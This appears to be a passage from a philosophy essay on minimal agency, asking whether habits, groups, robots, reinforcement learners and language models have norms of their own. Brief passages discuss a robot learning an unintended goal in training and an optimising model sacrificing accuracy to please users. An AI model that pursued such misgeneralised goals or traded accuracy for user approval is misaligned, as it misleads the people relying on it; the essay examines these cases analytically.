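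In the 2014 model, a habit's fading does affect the robot's behaviour, but not in a helpful way. Heavier nodes have more influence, so a fading habit loses influence to a stronger one just when its survival most depends on the robot returning to it. If all the nodes near the robot faded equally, they would drive the motors exactly as before, because the model averages their effects. The simulated cell wanders more widely when it is hungry, but a neglected habit causes no similar change, so on these equations its adaptation looks closer to the blind kind.

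Habits also differ from cells in a way that no change to the equations would remove. Repetition can't become bad for a habit the way sugar can become poisonous to a cell. A single habit has hardly any way of going wrong except by being interrupted or losing the surroundings it needs, as when someone switches off the light.

### Goals in a web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, accept that a single habit has a basic kind of norm but say that such a habit is more like a parasite than a subject. An agent's own norms require a web of habits that depend on one another. When someone reaches into a fridge, moving her arm depends on her leg holding her weight, and opening her hand depends on it having reached the handle. Each habit can help or harm the others, so a person can perform one habit perfectly and still go wrong.

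Barandiaran and Rama also want to explain goals without assuming an explicit plan. A common approach treats a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into. They point out that this makes failure impossible, because wherever the system ended up would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also stop attracting us once we have met them, as food does after a meal.

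They propose that a goal is a tension between the present situation and a condition that would resolve it. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, where the slopes guide the ball and the ball's weight changes the slopes. Agency lies in how the whole arrangement shapes the path, not in the ball, which only undergoes these forces. Reaching a goal changes the arrangement so that another goal takes over.

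Goals are also nested. In their example, someone wants to feel at ease at a party by drinking ginger ale from a particular glass, so she needs both the drink and the glass. She finds no ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry or a nearby shop, but a café has some. If the café had had none either, she would have had to give up the drink and find another way to feel at ease. The highest goal is to maintain the whole web, which they call the agent's behavioural identity.

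For behaviour to be goal-directed, they require three things:

- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Modulation.** The agent must be able to correct for disturbances or switch to another method if something blocks the way.
- **Termination.** After succeeding, the agent must move on. After failing, it must adjust, try something else or give up in favour of a goal that fits with its others. Checking a locked door over and over doesn't qualify.

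Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in babies. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more likely, and letting babies stand up for the trials at B makes it much less likely. The reach towards A repeats a well-practised movement, so it succeeds as a habit but fails as a way of getting the toy. They say the error lies in this lack of coordination between the movement and the goal it was supposed to serve.

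Their account answers Barrett better than the single habit did. It includes norms that forbid something, norms that require an agent to achieve something and norms about how to do it. The pianist's wrong note violates norms of the last two kinds. The account can also explain some novelty, because an agent whose usual methods fail has to look for new ones. But the agent's top goal is still to maintain its existing identity, so part of Barrett's complaint stands. That goal might explain why a lonely person joins a choir, if company already matters to her, but not why a contented person would take up the cello and want to become better than anything in her present life requires.

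### When a habit harms the body

Suppose a woman smokes after every meal. Each cigarette strengthens the habit, which counts as success by the habit's norm, but also damages her lungs, which counts as failure by her body's norm. The theories differ on which norm determines whether the woman herself has succeeded.

Under the 2009 definition, a change is adaptive if it helps to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system. The smoking habit may be one of those processes, so a change that sustains it can count as adaptive. Barandiaran and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they had in mind processes that support one another, but their wording allows it. If an organism contains several selves, as has been proposed, there are two verdicts, one for each self. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether the woman herself has done well or badly.

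For Barandiaran and Rama, whether a habit counts as a failure depends on how it affects the rest of a person's web of habits. If smoking leaves a smoker too breathless to sing or hike, it counts as a failure because it undermines other things she does. But if her friendships and working day are built around cigarette breaks, smoking might support the web for years while it is killing her.

A person's web of habits is a better standard for judging her actions than her body's survival, even though the web can't outlive the body. Barandiaran and Rama say that the body supports the web and that the web contributes to the body's upkeep, but the web's dependence on the body doesn't make survival the standard for every action. If it did, a hunger striker would count as failing even when her strike achieved exactly what she wanted. A bacterium has no such web, so its only standard is its metabolism.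 Even for a person, the web may not always provide an answer, because Barandiaran and Rama allow that she can have partly separate identities, such as parent and teacher, and they give no rule for ranking them.

Another response is to deny that the woman is acting when she smokes. Barandiaran and Rama suggest that compulsive behaviour may need a different explanation from goal-directed behaviour if it continues after the goal has been met. Some smoking may be like this, and so resemble the Parkinsonian tremor. But a smoker who finds the shop closed and walks to another one meets their requirement for goal-directed behaviour. Their test distinguishes pursuing a goal from mindless repetition, so it counts the skilful pursuit of a harmful goal as goal-directed too.

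### Social rules

People follow many norms that existed before they were born. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms don't originate wholly within the individual, but hold that it is always the individual who internalises them.

Suppose someone moves to a city where people stand on the right of escalators. At first she stands on the left, and people push past her. After a few weeks she stands on the right without thinking. If she forgets, she feels embarrassed and is more careful the next day. The rule came from other people, but she now succeeds or fails by it, and the result changes what she does. If she stood on the right only because a barrier kept her there, she would be conforming to the rule without having adopted it.

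In *Situated Agency*, McGann doubts that such norms ever become wholly internal to a person. McGann draws on the philosopher Erik Rietveld, who describes how skilled people feel that something specific needs changing. An architect looking at a model feels that the door should be higher, rather than just feeling uneasy. Rietveld's other example is a tailor, whose cutting can go well or badly depending on the fabric, current fashion and what customers are likely to want in a few months. These standards belong to a trade and a situation, and the tailor has learned to be sensitive to them.

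This seems right about the standard, since if fashion changes while the tailor is on holiday, her next jacket may fail before she has heard about the change. She has internalised a readiness to follow the standards of her trade and to correct herself when she falls short. That readiness is enough to make the failure hers, but she has a norm of her own in a weaker sense than a cell does, because the cell's organisation also determines what its norm requires.

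### Whether norms need a community

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) argue in *Enactivism, action and normativity* that no creature can establish or follow norms unless it has first taken part in social practices. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following.

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil does well with numbers below 1,000, but then says that 1,000 plus 2 is 1,004. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is still following the rule as he understood it, which was to add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and so on. All his earlier answers fit this rule too. If following a rule meant only acting in line with one's own interpretation of it, any answer could be made to fit, so no answer would be a mistake.

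Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that sense-making has the same defect. Each organism responds to its surroundings in its own way, and whatever keeps it stable counts as right. A real norm requires a difference between what seems right and what is right. They add that the agent must be able to realise it has gone wrong, which they think people learn by being trained and corrected by others.

On this view, a rule has to be one that others *could* understand and check, but nobody has to be watching when someone follows it. A person who already takes part in social practices can invent a card game for one player and follow its rules alone, and Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island.

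This last concession helps the enactive side, because observers can check whether a cell is meeting its norms. Anyone who knows the equation for Barandiaran and Egbert's cell can work out whether it is dying. The cell's response doesn't define what the cell needs, so the response can be wrong. The pupil, however, offers no standard except their own interpretation.

The objection is stronger against a single habit. Suppose the robot's pattern drifts a little each time it runs, and each run leaves new nodes behind. After a while the robot is doing something quite different, though each run was much like the one before. The habit sets no standard that would make the drift a mistake, which is very close to the pupil's situation. A web of habits is less vulnerable to the objection, because a reach that drifts too far will miss the handle.

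The demand that an agent be able to realise its mistakes is harder to meet. The frog that gets no meal from a pebble can register the failure without any training from other frogs. Registering a missing meal isn't the same as grasping that one did the wrong thing, as Heras-Escribano and colleagues could answer, but the normativity condition for minimal agency doesn't require such a grasp. Their own example shows how demanding their requirement is. They say that we can't normatively evaluate a two-year-old who uses swear words, because the child isn't aware of a better option. Perhaps we can't blame the child for swearing, but the child can surely still fail at something, such as reaching a toy.

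The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg describes something between the two. In her example, which *Animal Normativity* (Danón 2019) explains, a child learns from an adult to sort objects by colour before having any colour concepts. The child can't be following a rule about colours, but still has a sense that this object belongs in this pile, and may be upset to find one in the wrong pile. Danón suggests that chimpanzees may have a similar sense. Uninvolved females often protest loudly when an adult is aggressive towards an infant.

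These examples show that understanding norms may not require language or explicit rules. The child learned from an adult and the chimpanzees live in groups, so the examples don't show that this understanding can arise without a community. They also don't support attributing it to bacteria, since Ginsborg requires an awareness that a response is appropriate.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about what we are doing when we use normative language. Heras-Escribano and colleagues hold that when we say a bacterium is searching for food, we are interpreting its behaviour, not describing a fact about it. If so, no discovery about its chemistry could establish a norm. Defenders of the criterion can answer this as they answer Hume. They need only a standard of success that comes from the bacterium's own organisation, and that standard doesn't also have to determine the correct way to add.

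Heras-Escribano and colleagues have the better case on social rules. The pupil's answer of 1,004 is wrong because of how people use the plus sign, not because of anything in the pupil's metabolism, and always giving that answer could become a very stable habit. They also reject internalisation, using Wittgenstein's story of people who each carry a box that nobody else can look into. Everyone calls what is in their own box a "beetle", and they could all use the word in the same way even if the boxes held different things, or nothing. Similarly, they argue, we can know that a person can follow a norm without looking for it inside her. This counts against treating an internalised norm as a private object that she consults, but not against the example of the woman on the escalator, because anyone can see how her behaviour changes after she makes a mistake.

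### Groups, and people with their tools

If habits can maintain themselves across a brain, a body and its surroundings, perhaps interactions between people can too. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes both step to one side, then both to the other. Each step provokes the next, and the encounter continues although both want it to end. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that some social interactions become autonomous in this way while the participants remain autonomous. But De Jaegher and Tom Froese don't call the interaction an agent. According to McGann, they simply note that we don't normally think of interactions as having a perspective.

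Tomczyk is more willing to extend agency beyond individual organisms. Tomczyk argues that the enactive conditions can establish autonomous agency in systems that contain people but aren't themselves people, whereas Davidson's account can't. Groups can meet all three conditions, Tomczyk concludes, and so can "extended" systems, which consist of a person and a tool that helps her think. Neither kind of system is alive as a whole, but the living people in it ensure that it meets the conditions.

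This reliance on living members makes it harder to tell who the norms belong to. Suppose a woman with a poor memory runs her life with a notebook. She keeps it up to date, and it keeps her from missing meals and appointments. If she loses it, she buys another. The norm seems to be hers alone, because what matters is that she manages her life, not that this particular pair of woman and notebook survives.

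Some groups are better candidates. A choir can outlast all its original members, and it has requirements that no single member has, such as enough tenors. Members may keep it going even when most of them would rather stay at home. One could apply the test for metabolism-based behaviour to see whether the choir's own condition guides what it does, by changing what the choir needs without changing what its members personally need. If two tenors leave and the choir starts recruiting tenors, its condition has affected its behaviour. A sceptic would say that the remaining singers noticed the gap and wanted to fill it. Tomczyk could accept that, since a cell also responds to its needs only through what its molecules do. But singers, unlike molecules, have norms of their own, which might explain the recruiting just as well.

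## Whether machines have norms of their own

If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C and the room stays at 15°C, the thermostat has failed, but only the people in the room are worse off. The thermostat's norm is derived from the person who set it, whereas an intrinsic norm comes from the system's own organisation, as a cell's need for food does. Barandiaran and Egbert think all artificial systems so far have had only derived norms, because the standards for a robot or a car are largely independent of its ongoing operation.

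This verdict is less obvious for machines that learn from their mistakes. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. Although Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, they conclude that a reinforcement learner's standards come from outside it.

### Five machines and two questions

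The table applies both questions to five machines. Its answer for language models is more favorable than Rafiee and Sutton's, and they do not discuss the robot with simulated needs.

| Machine | Can it evaluate its own behaviour? | Are the standards its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | No | No, they come from the people who labelled the examples |
| Thermostat | Yes, but only by the present temperature | No, they come from whoever sets the dial |
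| Reinforcement learner | Yes, including delayed effects, while it is learning | No, they come from whoever wrote the reward function |
| Robot with simulated bodily needs | Yes, by changes in its simulated condition | No, unless its real body depends on meeting them |
| Language model used as an agent | Partly, by checking results and revising its work | No, they come from its training and its user |

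Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell harmless moles from melanomas in photographs. During training, a procedure compares each answer with a doctor's label and adjusts the program to reduce the error. In use, there are no labels, so nothing in the program changes if it classifies a melanoma as harmless. It may attach a confidence score of only 60 per cent to the answer, but the score would be the same if the answer were right.

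The thermostat does better, because a cold room changes its internal state and it switches on the heating in response. But it can't detect that yesterday's heating wasted fuel, because it responds only to the gap between the current temperature and the target. If someone turns the dial down to 10°C, the same cold room counts as a success, and the thermostat is no better or worse off.

The robot with simulated needs learns as Keramati and Gutkin describe. If its "energy level" is only a number in a program, the designer could move the set point from 100 to 50 without harming the robot. A real body is a better candidate for a source of norms. Rafiee and Sutton suggest that self-maintenance in a machine could concern its battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence.

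A flat battery stops a robot, but the robot's wheels and memory stay as they were, and someone can recharge it months later. Hardware deteriorates, but most robots wear out faster the more they move, so their activity doesn't preserve them. Learned skill seems a more promising source of norms. Artificial neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, so a robot might have to keep practising a skill to retain it. If the skill led the robot to practise, the skill would maintain itself much as the simulated robot's habits did.

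Rafiee and Sutton say that language models can't evaluate their outputs without relying on external signals. This seems too strict for a model that works as an agent. Such a model might edit a faulty program, run some tests, see that two have failed and edit the program again. The failed tests are external signals, but so is a reinforcement learner's reward. What matters is that the failure changes what the agent does next. Still, the agent only partly has norms of its own, because when no test is available, it has to judge its work with the same network that produced it.

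### Where reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what happens after each action, and a designer normally writes that function. The learner estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation. If r is the reward it has just received, V(s) is what it expected from the previous situation and V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, its error is

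δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each step. It can deliver the parcel in four steps from its starting place, so it estimates that it will earn 6 points. It then turns into an aisle from which it estimates only 3. Without discounting, the error is −1 + 3 − 6 = −4. This error marks the turn as bad before the parcel is delivered, and it makes the robot less likely to turn that way again. But if engineers stop the learning before they put the robot to work, it may no longer calculate this error.

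The robot calculates the −4 itself, but the designer chose the 10 and the −1. The designer could instead award 10 points for leaving parcels on the wrong shelf. The robot would learn to do that just as readily, and this would harm the warehouse's customers but not the robot. A cell's norm changes only if its organisation does, for example in a way that makes sugar poisonous to it.

Putting the reward function inside a robot's casing wouldn't make the standard of success the robot's own. For example, researchers who study intrinsic motivation often reward a learner for improving its predictions. A robot that can already predict how a ball rolls earns little reward from playing with the ball, but it may earn a lot from playing with an unfamiliar spring. What the robot should explore depends on what it has already learned, but the designer still decided that better prediction counts as success.

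Rafiee and Sutton also mention methods by which a learner constructs or reinterprets its goals. For example, a robot that tries to push a puck to one place and pushes it to another can learn from the attempt as if the second place had been the target. This is an efficient way to learn, but it also shows how little the original failure mattered to the robot. A hungry bird that finds an empty nest would still be hungry if it treated the empty nest as its goal.

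### Whether evolution is a designer too

One might reply that animals didn't choose their goals either. Rats got their taste for sugar from natural selection, so if a robot's norms are derived because a designer chose its reward, a rat's norms should be derived too.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that being designed rules out having intrinsic norms. Defenders of the organisational account can't hold this view, because they would say that even a cell a chemist had built from scratch has norms of its own.

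But the reply doesn't show that the warehouse robot has norms of its own. On the organisational account, rats needed food before selection could favour the hungrier ones. Evolution shaped the bodies that have these needs, but it didn't make food valuable to bodies that could do equally well without it. The robot's designer did something similar by awarding points for deliveries, which make no difference to the robot's survival.

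One can test for this difference by removing the signal that guides the behaviour. A rat that loses its appetite still needs food and will starve without it, but the warehouse robot has no remaining need to make deliveries if someone deletes its reward function.

The test is less clear for norms that don't serve survival. If a pianist loses all interest in the piano, it is hard to say she still fails by not playing. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, her playing belonged to a web of habits, so giving it up might disrupt her friendships or her working day. The warehouse robot has no such web, but this argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't develop one. Its designer would then have supplied the starting conditions, as parents and teachers do for a child.

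A norm also doesn't become a machine's own just because the designer didn't intend it. Suppose a designer trains a robot by rewarding it for reaching a coin that, during training, is always at the right-hand end of a course, and the robot learns to run right wherever the coin is. The designer didn't intend this, but nothing about the robot makes running right correct either, so we have found only a regular pattern in its behavior.

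### Philosophers who count reinforcement learners as agents

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learners are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, such as the classifier, are not. Both kinds of system meet Fred Dretske's conditions for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But a reinforcement learner is also sensitive to the consequences of its outputs, and can use their effects on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. A supervised learner only learns to produce better outputs for individual inputs.

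A chess program that learned to copy grandmasters might sacrifice its queen because grandmasters did so in similar positions, while a reinforcement learner might make the same move because such sacrifices had helped it win. The reinforcement learner has this tendency because of what the tendency achieves, so the tendency seems to fit Larry Wright's definition of a function. If the sacrifice loses the game, the learner can register a mistake and change how it plays.

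In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that these systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can even act for reasons, in a sense Butlin thinks reasonable.

This is a good account of how a system can pursue a standard, but pursuing a standard doesn't make it the system's own. The chess program can detect that its sacrifice was a mistake relative to winning, but losing isn't bad for the program, and the norm it uses belongs to someone else. A bacterium that follows its norms blindly has norms of its own, but they play no part in guiding it. The normativity condition requires a system to be guided by its own norms, so neither case meets it fully. Someone who cares mainly about explaining flexible behaviour could reasonably count the chess program as the better example of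 an agent.

Other recent definitions also leave out the origin of the norm. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. This definition deliberately includes artificial systems. It would probably include a chess program that compares possible moves and exclude a bacterium. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, takes reinforcement learning to be the basis of agency in artificial systems and asks whether such agents could be morally responsible, which requires much more than minimal agency.

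### Language models by the 2009 conditions

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024; journal version 2025) applies the three conditions of minimal agency to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and concludes that these models are not autonomous agents.

They think the models fail the individuality condition because people and other machines build and maintain them. It is even unclear what the individual would be. The candidates are the text passing through the network, the network's operations, and the hardware, but the hardware works the same way whatever the text is about.

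They argue that a language model also lacks norms of its own, because it doesn't have to act to avoid falling apart. During its first stage of training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual next words in human texts and adjusts the model to reduce the error, which engineers define. Later, other people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

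Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models partly meet the asymmetry criterion. They compare the process a prompt starts to something rolling downhill, but the model partly reshapes the slope because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Engineers strengthen this effect when they give a model memory, planning methods, tools or other models to work with.

A model's output can still look purposeful. When it writes a recipe, it puts the steps in an order that produces the dish, because it learned from recipes written by cooks with that purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output purpose-structured and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". When a model writes a plan and then follows it, the derived purpose in the plan shapes what it writes next. This explains how a model can pursue a long task without the task mattering to it.

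They argue less convincingly that a language model's failure to recognise its mistakes unless someone asks it to look for them is evidence that it has no norms of its own. But they also say that newer "reasoning" models often have self-evaluation built in. More importantly, having a norm doesn't require detecting failure, as the example of radiation showed, and a thermostat detects failure to meet a norm that isn't its own. Their case rests on the lack of self-maintenance, so a model that became excellent at correcting itself wouldn't undermine it.

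A harder case would be a language model that earns money by writing software and uses the money to rent the computers it runs on. If it earned too little, it would stop running. This would still be true if someone deleted its instruction to keep running, so it would pass the test that the warehouse robot failed. A defender of the 2009 conditions could answer that the model's files wouldn't decay when it stopped, and that someone could restart it unchanged, like the robot with the flat battery. The model does differ from a cell in this way, but it is much closer to a cell than an ordinary chatbot is. The defender would then have to say whether a norm requires the risk of permanent destruction or only the risk of stopping.

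### Whether agency is relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, challenge the whole attempt to say which systems really have norms. They work from the 2009 definition, which they divide into four conditions by separating having a goal from adapting behaviour to pursue it. They argue that one can judge each condition only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that they regard as arbitrary:

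- To identify an individual, one has to draw a boundary. A stick in someone's hand might be part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on the activity.
- To find the source of an action, one has to choose causal variables, and different choices can make an agent appear in the model or disappear from it.
- To say that a system has a goal, one needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones.
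- To say that a system adapts, one has to decide which changes count. A program that always answers the same chess position with the same move is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

On normativity, they point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives 20°C could have the goal of giving 20°C. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing observers that it is a rock. They add a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's reward function from its behaviour. If the reward is zero in every situation, no behaviour earns more than any other, so every behaviour is optimal and the zero reward function fits every system. To exclude such answers, one has to add a principle, such as preferring simple explanations or asking, as Daniel Dennett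 does, whether talk of goals is useful.

If this is right, organisms have no special status. A bacterium would be swimming to feed itself under one frame and to look like a bacterium under another. A norm could be intrinsic only relative to a frame in which it counts as meaningful, and there would be no further fact about whether the norm was the bacterium's own.

A defender of intrinsic norms can accept much of this. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a norm, since the cell and the particle could follow the same path. But the normativity condition concerns a system's organisation, which researchers can investigate by intervening. A bacterium with no other food starves if its uptake of sugar is blocked, whatever goal an observer attributes to it. Abel and colleagues themselves note that behaviour underdetermines reward "without intervention".

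Critics could answer that treating starvation as failure, and not just as something that happens, is itself a commitment. This is Hume's problem again, and the defender's best answer is still the causal loop that keeps a cell's parts in existence. A rock's rolling does nothing to keep the rock in existence. The loop gives a non-arbitrary reason to treat the cell's starvation as failure.

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that identifying a meaningful goal requires a further principle. They also need to show that any such principle is as good as any other, but this doesn't follow, and they only assume it. They admit that they have no formal proof and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If one of these principles is defensible, agency could depend on a frame without being arbitrary.

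The regress of observers supported the individuality condition, but it doesn't help the defender here, because Abel and colleagues could say that facts relative to a frame hold whether or not anyone adopts that frame. A train, for example, has a speed relative to a passing car even if nobody measures it.

The objection applies to organisms to some extent, since whether a state is viable can depend on how much detail a model includes, but it applies more strongly to machines. A cell's activity favours one boundary, the membrane it builds, while nothing in the warehouse robot's activity favours drawing its boundary to include the reward function or to exclude it.

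### Whether optimisation rules out norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built on optimisation can't be responsive to norms, however capable they become. The main targets are language models trained with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a single score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

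The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any finite system's processing sometimes goes wrong.
2. To be governed by norms, a system therefore needs a monitor that stops it before it crosses a boundary.
3. If the monitor worked by reasoning, it could go wrong in the same way and would need another monitor, and so on without end.
4. The monitor must therefore be a direct interrupt that stands outside the reasoning.
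5. In an optimising system, every step maximises a single score, so nothing stands outside the maximising.
6. Such a system therefore can't be governed by norms.

This argument is partly right, because a large weight isn't the same as a prohibition. If accuracy adds 100 points to a score and pleasing the user could add 101, a system that maximises the total will sacrifice accuracy. But if pleasing the user can never add more than 50 points, the system will always choose accuracy, so a single score can produce a boundary that the system never crosses. Sarma would say that this is still only a strong preference, because the system would cross the boundary if the rewards were different.

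The most serious gap is in step 5. During training, a procedure adjusts the language model to increase its score. When someone uses the model, it calculates probabilities for the next word, and a sampling procedure picks one. Nothing in this process has to calculate a reward. Training may have produced a mechanism that works as an interrupt, but one would have to look inside the model to find out. Sarma makes the same distinction for humans, arguing that evolution optimised our ancestors for fitness but produced creatures that don't maximise fitness. If evolution can produce something that isn't an optimiser, Sarma needs a reason why training can't.

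Sarma also says that outside observation can show that a system lacks the interrupt but can never prove that it has one, even in humans. Yet Sarma treats humans as the clear example of a system that has it. Sarma replies that demanding evidence presupposes the norms in question. But someone can accept that evidence matters and still ask for evidence that human brains contain this particular mechanism. Here the argument assumes the difference between humans and machines that it is meant to prove.

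Sarma argues that external safety filters don't count because they manage the optimiser from outside. This depends on drawing the boundary around the optimiser alone. If the system includes the filter, some of its behaviour isn't the result of maximising. Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries is a problem for this argument, since Sarma doesn't say what makes an interrupt part of a machine in the way that pain is part of an animal. Sarma does allow that whether a system with added non-optimising parts could qualify depends on its particular design.

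Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't settle whether machines can be minimal agents. Sarma is concerned with norms such as not asserting something without evidence, and requires a system to have some boundaries it won't trade for anything else. An animal that weighs hunger against thirst on a single scale makes such trades constantly. Sarma's example of an interrupt is a hand jerking back from a hot stove, which is a reflex, and the 2009 account leaves open whether reflexes are actions.

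### A system that changes its own goals

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to show how a physical system could determine its own actions. Their model has two levels. The lower one contains physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network. These quantities determine certain functions, which can't change unless the quantities do. The upper level contains an equation that the functions should satisfy, and feedback adjusts the physical quantities until they do. A separate rule, P, changes the equation from time to time. Leaving out inputs and other variables, the model is

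x(t+1) = p(x(t), error)

c(T+1) = P(c(T))

where x stands for the physical quantities and c for the symbols that spell out the equation.

For example, let X be the function that doubles a number and Y the function that adds 3. The current equation requires that their order not matter. For an input d, adding first gives 2d + 6 and doubling first gives 2d + 3, so the error is 3. Feedback can remove this error by changing Y to add 0. P then replaces the equation with one that requires applying X twice to give the same result as applying it once. Doubling twice gives 4d, not 2d, so the system has a new error, which it could remove by changing X to multiply by 1.

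Ohmura and colleagues take P to play the role of the "I" that initiates action. They show from their model that if the equation never changed, the physical quantities and the laws governing them would alone determine what the system did, whereas with P, one also has to know which equation is in force.

They also claim that the upper level has causal power that doesn't reduce to the lower one. This depends on what they include in the lower level. A computer running the model would have to store the equation in its physical memory. If that memory counts as part of the lower level, a single set of physical laws covers the whole system. The upper level is independent because the definitions leave the stored equation out. A programmable thermostat has a similar division, since its timer can change the target from 20°C to 16°C at night regardless of the room's temperature.

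Ohmura and colleagues say that their model satisfies the 2009 conditions, but concede that it isn't yet clear how "meaningful" goals arise within it. They think the model can still meet the normativity condition because it can generate goals and pursue them by feedback. But generating a goal internally isn't enough to make missing it a failure for the system. If P chose each new equation by tossing a coin, the goals would come from inside the system and feedback would register every error, yet it would make no difference to the system how the coin landed.

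The model could avoid this problem if P depended on what kept the system going. When the system's reserves fell, P might select an equation whose solution restored them. If the system failed to solve the equation in time, all of it, including P, would break down. The norm would then come from that dependence. A system with one level of laws could have the same dependence, as Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell does.
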